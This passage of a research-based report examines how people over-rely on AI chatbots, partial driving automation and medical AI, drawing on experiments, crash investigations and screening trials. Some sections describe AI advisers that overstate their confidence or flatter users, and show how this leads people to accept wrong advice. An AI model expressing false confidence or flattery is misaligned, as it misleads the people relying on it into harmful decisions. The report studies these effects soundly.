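Fluency is the most obvious cue, though wrong answers are usually just as fluent as right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. This is plausible, but their experiments did not vary how fluent the answers were. They acknowledge that people may instead have trusted the AI, or felt it was easier to commit themselves with an answer already on the screen.

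Users also give themselves few chances to notice errors. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes research in which people usually asked the AI a question only once and accepted the result. The researchers think such shallow use may leave people without the cues they need to judge how well they did.

An explanation can help if it makes the error easier to see, as the highlighted route did in the maze experiments. But Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation with every wrong answer, and people still accepted four in five of those answers. If the medicines assistant explains that two drugs are safe together because different enzymes break them down, most patients cannot tell whether that is true, so the explanation does not help them judge the answer.

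Readers may take the presence of a citation as evidence that a claim is sound, even if they never open the source. This evidence is unreliable when a model can attach a plausible source to a false claim. Connecting the model to a library of real documents does not fully solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found legal research tools of this type still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better.

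Agreement also reassures people. The lawyer in the trademark case seems to have treated three rounds of AI review as a substitute for looking up the cases. Agreement is weaker evidence when the systems tend to make the same mistakes. If two medicines assistants each gave a wrong "safe" answer once in 10,000 questions, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together once in 100 million. If the second assistant repeated half of the first one's errors, both would be wrong together once in 20,000, so asking the second would only halve the risk. A user who sees two assistants agree cannot tell which situation applies. In the drone experiment, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot happened to agree with them, even though its agreement was worthless as evidence.

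Flattery, which made advisers more persuasive in the experiments of Jones and colleagues, is the least informative sign of all.

### Can people use an AI's stated confidence?

Stated confidence could be much more useful than these other signs, because developers can try to calibrate it so that, for example, the answers an AI gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Suppose the medicines assistant expressed doubt about half of its wrong "safe" answers and only 1% of its right ones. About 1 in 200 of the answers given with doubt would be wrong, compared with about 1 in 20,000 of the rest. Calling the pharmacist would prevent nearly $450 of expected loss when the assistant expressed doubt, but only about $4.55 when it didn't, which is slightly less than the call costs. A patient who called only when the assistant expressed doubt would make about one call per 100 questions and avoid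 almost half of the deaths. The total cost, including the remaining risk, would be about $5.55 per question, compared with $6 for calling every time and $10 for never calling.

An AI's stated doubt helps only if it is genuine, and people are bad at noticing when it isn't. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to guess which city a photograph showed, then showed them an AI's suggestion with a confidence score before they made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

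Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. People with this AI adopted wrong advice at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for people whose AI was calibrated. Understated confidence led people to reject good advice. The calibrated AI raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave them feedback on each practice task and showed them how well the AI had done overall. Now 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they adopted less of the AI's wrong advice. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so they did no better overall. Users can know that an AI is overconfident without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

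With enough practice, people can learn to correct for an AI's exaggerated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's guesses about which colour of dot was most common, and its stated confidence in each guess. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so participants could use only the confidence score to judge whether the AI was right. They learned the outcome after each of 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, the accuracy of their judgements rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.

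Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the person believes it is right with probability v, where

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 thinks the AI is exactly as likely to be right as it claims. At the start, the estimated averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a typical person thought the AI was about 65% likely to be right when it claimed 50% confidence, and about 89% likely when it claimed 90%.

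After each trial the person compares the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with what they expected. They then adjust both numbers:

change in b = α × (g − v)

change in w = α × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

The learning rate α sets how strongly people react to seeing the AI get an answer right or wrong. In the full model it differs between b and w, and between right and wrong answers. A typical participant starts out believing that the AI has an 89% chance of being right when it claims 90% confidence. With a learning rate of 0.1 throughout, seeing one such answer fail lowers that belief to 83%, while seeing one succeed raises it to 90%.

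In the model, a user who never learns that an answer was wrong (a silent failure) may record it as a success, so g is 1 when it should be 0. Their belief then rises to 90% when it should have fallen to 83%, and the error makes them slightly more trusting.

People found it especially hard to learn a reversed confidence signal, where the AI was more often right when it claimed low confidence. In that condition, 44% of participants still had not adapted in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

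Li and Steyvers suggest that designers may not need to calibrate an AI's confidence so carefully if people can learn to correct for it. That might be reasonable when errors are common and visible, as in their study, where the AI was wrong half the time and participants found out immediately. But a user who asked the medicines assistant one question a day would encounter about one error in 27 years, and might not recognise it. When failures are this rare and hard to see, developers have to calibrate the AI's confidence themselves.

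### What developers ask of their models

The leading AI companies say they want their models to be honest about uncertainty. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has listed honesty and transparency among its five main values. Earlier versions were more specific, ranking no answer above a wrong one and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. Under Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where it matters and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has.

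These principles don't specify how much doubt an assistant should mention. In the medicines example, the patient should call the pharmacist whenever the chance of an error is above one in 18,000. To advise this patient well, an assistant would have to distinguish an answer that is 99.99% likely to be right from one that is 99.999% likely to be right, and recommend a call only for the first. "I'm fairly sure" is far too coarse to convey that difference. When errors are this serious, the assistant may help more by recommending a call for particular drugs than by describing its confidence.

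Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. This test is sensible for most tasks but weaker when failures are hidden. A patient who has had hundreds of good answers might reflect carefully and still endorse never phoning the pharmacist, because nothing in their experience shows what the calls would prevent. Their endorsement would mean little unless they knew how often the answers fail and how much harm a failure could do.

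There is good evidence that the way a model expresses confidence affects whether people take its advice. In the city experiment, people adopted the AI's advice 70% of the time when it overstated its confidence, 57% when it was calibrated and 40% when it understated its confidence, although it was equally accurate in all three groups. So a model that followed the rules on uncertainty would probably change how much its users rely on it, and would improve their judgment of when to rely on it if it expressed doubt about the answers that were more likely to be wrong. If a model simply hedged more often, its users would reject more good advice.

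It is less clear whether the rules reliably produce such a model. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose makers had already published rules about uncertainty, and to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the most obscure question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. This shows that written rules had not eliminated the problem by mid-2026, but one question chosen for its difficulty cannot show how often models fail in this way. There is even less evidence on dependence. None of these experiments tested a model that encouraged people to rely on it less, so they cannot show whether its users would check more, switch to a less cautious assistant or take no notice.

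## How do drivers behave when the car nearly always drives well?

Partial driving automation combines lane centring, which steers the car within its lane, with adaptive cruise control, which controls its speed and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must watch the road and take over whenever the system gets something wrong. Chatbot users often have no way to check an answer, but a driver can usually see a stopped car by looking up. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers (IIHS, 2024). Probably no other technology has relied on so many members of the public to supervise a machine that seldom fails but can kill when it does.

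### A month with the system

Kasneci and Kasneci's idea of calibration debt predicts that people check a system less the longer it works well. Driving studies can test this because they follow the same people for weeks. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people around Boston a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks and filmed them. The table shows how much of their highway driving time they spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as phones, the car's controls, food and grooming.

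| Group | Weeks 1–2, system off | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, system off | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B fit the prediction. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but within a month their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start, much like the people who followed AI advisers heavily from the first conversation. These drivers spent more time on highways, had newer software and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, and it's unclear from the study which of these made the difference.

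The figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. The ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so their 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. The rise was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. Group C drove with Pilot Assist for 26 hours, so its high level of distraction is more convincing. But drivers chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because the road was easy or because they wanted to eat.

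IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that ten Volvo drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These drivers were group A in the later analysis, so the two reports are not independent evidence. Group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of Pilot Assist time in the last two weeks, up from 0.5%, while group B almost never did this.

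### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Carmakers use reminders to keep drivers attentive, and drivers learn how the reminders work. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. At that time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the force drivers applied to the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

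Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which reminders escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time and go back to what they were doing. Around the time of the alerts, they more often looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. An engineer who looked only at escalations might wrongly conclude that drivers were becoming more attentive.

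They understandably learned this quickly, since a reminder comes every few miles and stops as soon as the driver responds, whereas a failure that would cause a crash is far too rare for most people to learn anything from in a month. About half of the warnings also came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, which probably encouraged people to treat them as a nuisance. The most extreme behaviour was less typical, since one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out.

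### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

Better reminders can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but that may not be enough to prevent a crash. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The automation worked almost perfectly for about 30 minutes, then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

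*Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview by Mueller, cites this work as evidence that over-trust can stop people from intervening even when they can see a hazard. The drivers seem to have expected the car to act. People on a test track may also trust the researchers not to let them crash, so the 28% may not apply on public roads. Even so, a driver who sees an obstacle has to realise, in time to stop, that the car won't brake.

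How a system responds to drivers may also affect their behavior. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer are less willing to steer in tricky situations than drivers whose systems let them share the steering.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera monitors their eyes. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph and killed three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that over-reliance contributed to both crashes.

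The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the first crash, in San Antonio. The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The road was lit, and the stopped Honda was in a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds. The car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds, the driver looked ahead for at most about one second, and the final glance lasted 0.2 seconds.

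The monitoring system nevertheless classed the driver as attentive during those five seconds. It alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance back of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. Such a brief glance is a poor check when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people who briefly viewed road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

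BlueCruise failed to slow down partly because of a deliberate design choice. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford was concerned that the car might otherwise mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake suddenly in traffic. The automatic emergency brakes still work at those speeds, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect them to recognise a stationary car in conditions like these. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a system for avoiding crashes, but doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. A driver could watch the car slow for moving traffic for thousands of miles without learning that it may not slow for a stopped car.

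A Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mainly about how Ford designed the system.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about over-reliance because the driver might have crashed without automation. The driver was impaired by alcohol, had probably been using a phone, and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Still, the monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, so it would not have issued an alert for the phone use.

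The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) mentions four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. The investigation has reached engineering analysis, a stage required before a recall, and appears to be still open.

### Tesla and poor visibility

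NHTSA's main investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) concerns poor camera visibility that the system should have warned drivers about. The system relies entirely on cameras, which work poorly in glare or dust, and Tesla added software to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that an updated version of the software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

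Drivers can't fully make up for a camera's weakness in glare, because the same glare may also dazzle them, making a failure hardest to notice when it is most likely.

NHTSA raised the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that it now covers 3.2 million cars. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. A separate investigation began in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or drove in the wrong lane (UA.News, *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*).

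### Three fatal crashes in half a billion miles

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reported that Ford had told regulators of 32 crashes since 2021, three of them fatal, in which its hands-free system was suspected to be on. The NTSB counted 35 reports up to December 2025, also with three fatal crashes. Ford replied that it had "safely enabled more than half a billion miles of travel".

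BlueCruise's three fatal crashes in 500 million miles killed at least four people, including two in one crash. That is at least 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the average of 1.09 for American roads that Kalra and Paddock used. Comparing that average with BlueCruise's 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would overstate its safety, because the average counts deaths. Three crashes are also too few for a precise estimate. If they happened independently, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of fatal crashes runs from about 0.12 to 1.75 per 100 million miles.

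The larger problem is that hands-free BlueCruise works only on highways with entrance and exit ramps, which have few pedestrians and no ordinary junctions. If these roads had half the average death rate, the right benchmark would be about 0.55, and 0.8 would look worse than average instead of better. BlueCruise cars are also newer than most and have features such as automatic emergency braking. A fair comparison would use similar cars and drivers on the same roads with the system off.

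The crash count is also uncertain. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. There may be other crashes that Ford never heard about. But carmakers have to report crashes in which partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver's hands were on the wheel. If Ford's half a billion miles covers only hands-free driving, dividing the number of reported crashes by that mileage overstates the crash rate.

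Even a perfect count would measure the car and the driver together. When BlueCruise doesn't brake for a stopped car and the driver does, the trip still adds to the safe miles. The ratio is therefore little help in estimating how often the system would crash on its own, which drivers need to know to decide how closely to watch it.

Tesla's safety claims have similar faults, according to a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, objects that Tesla compared its own crashes that set off airbags with a federal count of crashes that led to a vehicle being towed, which includes many milder ones. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, and counted only crashes within five seconds of the system being on. Outsiders can't calculate a better figure from the federal crash reports, because NHTSA doesn't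 require companies to report how far their cars have travelled.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing cars of the same model with and without the system. IIHS did this for Nissan and BMW cars, using police reports from 17 states. Nissan Rogues with crash warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither. Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer, and those that had lane centring as well had 62% fewer.

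The researchers concluded that headlights, or other differences between the cars or their drivers, probably explained the apparent reduction in some crashes among Rogues with lane centring. The reduction was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little use for the system. It was greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. In the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to the one type of crash the researchers could study, in which a car leaves its lane.

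These studies provide no good evidence of a benefit, but they could easily miss one. They don't record whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and most people use it only occasionally. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles and it cut crashes on those miles by 20%, total crashes would fall by only 2%. An equally large harm would be just as hard to see. The cars were also between 5 and 11 years old when the study came out, and newer systems may work better.

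The institute's leaders have described this evidence differently. In 2024, its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation systems to power windows and heated seats. In June 2026, Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* quoted Jessica Jermakian, the institute's senior vice president of vehicle research, on adaptive cruise control with lane centring: "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology". She added that people are more likely to be distracted when they use it. In July, Harkey told WTOP (2026) that partial automation systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", but worried that they might encourage distraction.

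Both statements can be true, because Jermakian was describing the data so far and Harkey was describing what the systems can do. But Harkey cited no new crash study, and Mueller still writes of partial automation in her overview that "we don't know if it improves safety", which seems the fairest summary. It applies only to cars that need a supervising driver, since driverless taxis have a separate safety record.

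### "If drivers pay attention"

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention. This is plausible, because an attentive driver and a working system can each catch some of the other's mistakes. But even if the claim is true, the system could cause more crashes by making drivers less attentive.

The example below takes its shares of distracted time from group C's first two weeks in the Volvo study. The crash rates are invented.

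| | Time distracted | Crashes per 10 million miles when attentive | Crashes per 10 million miles when distracted | Crashes per 10 million miles overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System off | 15% | 10 | 50 | 16 |
| System on | 32% | 8 | 40 | 18 |

In this example, the system makes both attentive and distracted drivers 20% safer, yet the overall crash rate rises because people are distracted more often. The system would have to cut both rates by about 30% to keep the overall rate from rising. The real figures could be more favorable to carmakers, particularly if people mostly let themselves get distracted on quiet stretches of road. Carmakers can also affect how attentive drivers are. A company that makes safety depend on attention has to show how attentive its customers are, and the figure of half a billion miles doesn't measure that.

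### Names and advertising

The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests that the car needs no help, although Tesla warns that the driver must supervise. According to the letter from Senator Markey's office, a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Tesla has also shared a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy and called its system "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". Such marketing could encourage people to use the system to make up for an impairment, even though the driver must be able to take over at once.

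The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety* reports a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 people who work in transport, two-thirds of whom thought that advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which did not measure what drivers believe after seeing the advertisements.

Drivers can overestimate what a system does even when its name suggests much less. The Wall Street Journal reviewed Ford's internal research, which included a 2018 trial of General Motors' Super Cruise with more than 40 drivers. One in four wrongly believed the car would correct itself if its steering failed and it left the lane. In a 2019 trial of Ford's own system, 60% believed this. Ford says it then improved its displays and messages, and that nearly everyone in later tests understood the critical features after one drive.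 *Ford BlueCruise Lawsuit Says Updates Are a Nightmare* quotes Ford, which now tells customers that BlueCruise "is not safety equipment and it is not self-driving".

Honest wording is worthwhile, but Victor's drivers crashed despite clear instructions, and years of trouble-free driving may persuade people more than any slogan. Carscoops reports that Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, had used Tesla's system for years before he crashed in 2026. He bent down to pick up a phone, wrongly believing the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. He said afterwards that at 20 mph with the system on, "I honestly have zero worries".

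## How do clinicians and patients rely on medical AI?

Nurses and doctors notice some of medical AI's mistakes, but in several experiments a wrong suggestion left trained staff doing worse than they did without AI. They have spent years learning to make the judgements that the AI assists with, so they should be better at noticing mistakes than most people who supervise a partly automated car, who have no special training for the task.

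### Nurses and an early-warning system

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment the three had just published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI annotations highlighting relevant vital-sign data, or with both. Good performance meant rating emergency patients high and the others low.

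Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more than 100% presumably means participants worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, and its misleading predictions led nurses to get those cases wrong too. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

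Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and colleagues therefore doubt that participants made too little effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

They also argue that average performance can hide rare, severe failures. Suppose an AI improves a nurse's performance by 60% in 99 cases out of 100 and worsens it by 108% in the remaining case. Average performance still rises by 58%. The average would improve unless the AI misled the nurse in more than a third of cases.

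The hospital may still have good reason to use the system. In this example, the harm would outweigh the benefit only if each point of performance lost in the bad case mattered more than 55 times as much as a point gained elsewhere. A missed emergency could easily matter that much more than a better rating for a stable patient, but some of the gains are also emergencies that the nurse would otherwise have missed. An average of ratings doesn't account for the consequences of each case, so the hospital needs to weigh them for both the losses and the gains.

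Nearly all the participants were students, and no patient's life depended on their ratings. The researchers deliberately tested the AI at its best and worst, so the study shows what a misleading prediction can do but doesn't measure how often nurses on a ward would see one.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest, and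 their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups scored the same on those, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it. All of them also had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is, because wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

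In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the AI's choice and the passages it cited from medical texts. They judged whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

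The doctors' reactions depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

A citation that seemed to support the AI's answer was a better sign that the answer was right than fluency or flattery. In a subset of questions that three doctors each rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Doctors were therefore sensible to pay attention to the citations. But when the answer was wrong and the cited passage was on the right subject, the citation removed most of the doctors' resistance to the answer.

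The 65% figure comes from only 23 decisions. The doctors also judged the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

Doctors in the study also often under-relied on the AI. They failed to adopt the AI's right answer 61 times when their own was wrong, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 17 times. The AI was right in about 87.5% of all decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. But they would then have been wrong in the 31 decisions where they correctly kept their own answer over the AI's wrong one.

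Other trials have also found that doctors with AI do no better than the AI alone. Sánchez describes one by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors scored 76% on complex written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it for a first or a second opinion, but the doctors with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

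Doctors can sometimes catch most of an AI's errors. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually identified these errors, and assessments made with the AI contained fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, which a cardiologist can quickly check against the records. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is harder to check because the doctor has to reason through the case again.

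### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but not reliably. The best-known evidence is an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

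| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested a wrong rating, very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than real products do, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

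In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers were less swayed by the AI's false alarms than inexperienced readers. Nine readers looked at brain scans, including some on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 readings in each condition, so the result is promising but tentative.

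The two studies' results may differ because the readers had to check different things. An AI that marks a suspected aneurysm shows the reader exactly where to look, and an expert can recognise when the mark is on a harmless variation in the vessel. Dratsch's radiologists had to choose a category for the whole mammogram, which leaves more room for doubt.

Neither result shows that expertise protects readers when an AI misses a finding and so leaves no mark for them to examine. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional readers of screening mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high number of AI errors.

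Experts may also gain less from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors perform better but not specialists. Biased answers from the AI greatly reduced the gain. A hospital might therefore see the largest average benefit among the junior staff who are most exposed to wrong advice. However, Morey and colleagues conclude from their own and others' studies that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

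Regular use of AI might erode even experienced clinicians' skills. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. The endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those performed without it in the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, and nobody has shown that it lasts.

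Some of this susceptibility has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### How screening can improve while readers are misled

The strongest evidence for medical AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single reader.

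*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

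These percentages depend on which cancers were diagnosed after the screening. The trial counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it before the next screening round or within two years of the last round. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, so it detected 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Standard screening found 5.0 and missed 1.76.

Screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but missed only about 0.2 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared later, and finding these early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless cancers. The fall in missed cancers could be due to chance, although the result rules out a rise of 20% or more.

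Even so, the trial is good evidence against the view that relying on AI must make screening worse. It involved patients in a real screening programme, while the experiments in which AI misled readers used small groups and many planted errors.

AI can help radiologists find more cancers overall while making them miss more of the cancers it doesn't flag. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the AI flags 850 of them. Without the AI, radiologists would find 74% of the cancers in both the flagged and unflagged groups. With it, they would find 88% of the flagged cancers but only 40% of the unflagged ones, because they would search those scans less carefully. The total found would still rise from 740 to 808.

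| | Found among the 850 the AI flags | Found among the 150 it misses | Total found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 629 | 111 | 740 |
| With AI | 748 | 60 | 808 |

In this invented example, the programme finds 68 more cancers, but at least 51 women whose cancers radiologists would have found without the AI now receive a false all-clear. Over-reliance harms those women, yet the overall detection rate improves. The Swedish detection rates also combine the cancers that the AI flagged with those it missed, so they cannot show whether radiologists became worse at finding the cancers it missed.

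Assigning second readers to the high-risk scans may also have helped the Swedish programme, because cancers are less rare in those scans and so easier to catch.

### Patients who ask a chatbot what to do

Some people consult medical AI before contacting a clinician. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and a chatbot under-triages when it recommends less urgent care than the patient needs.

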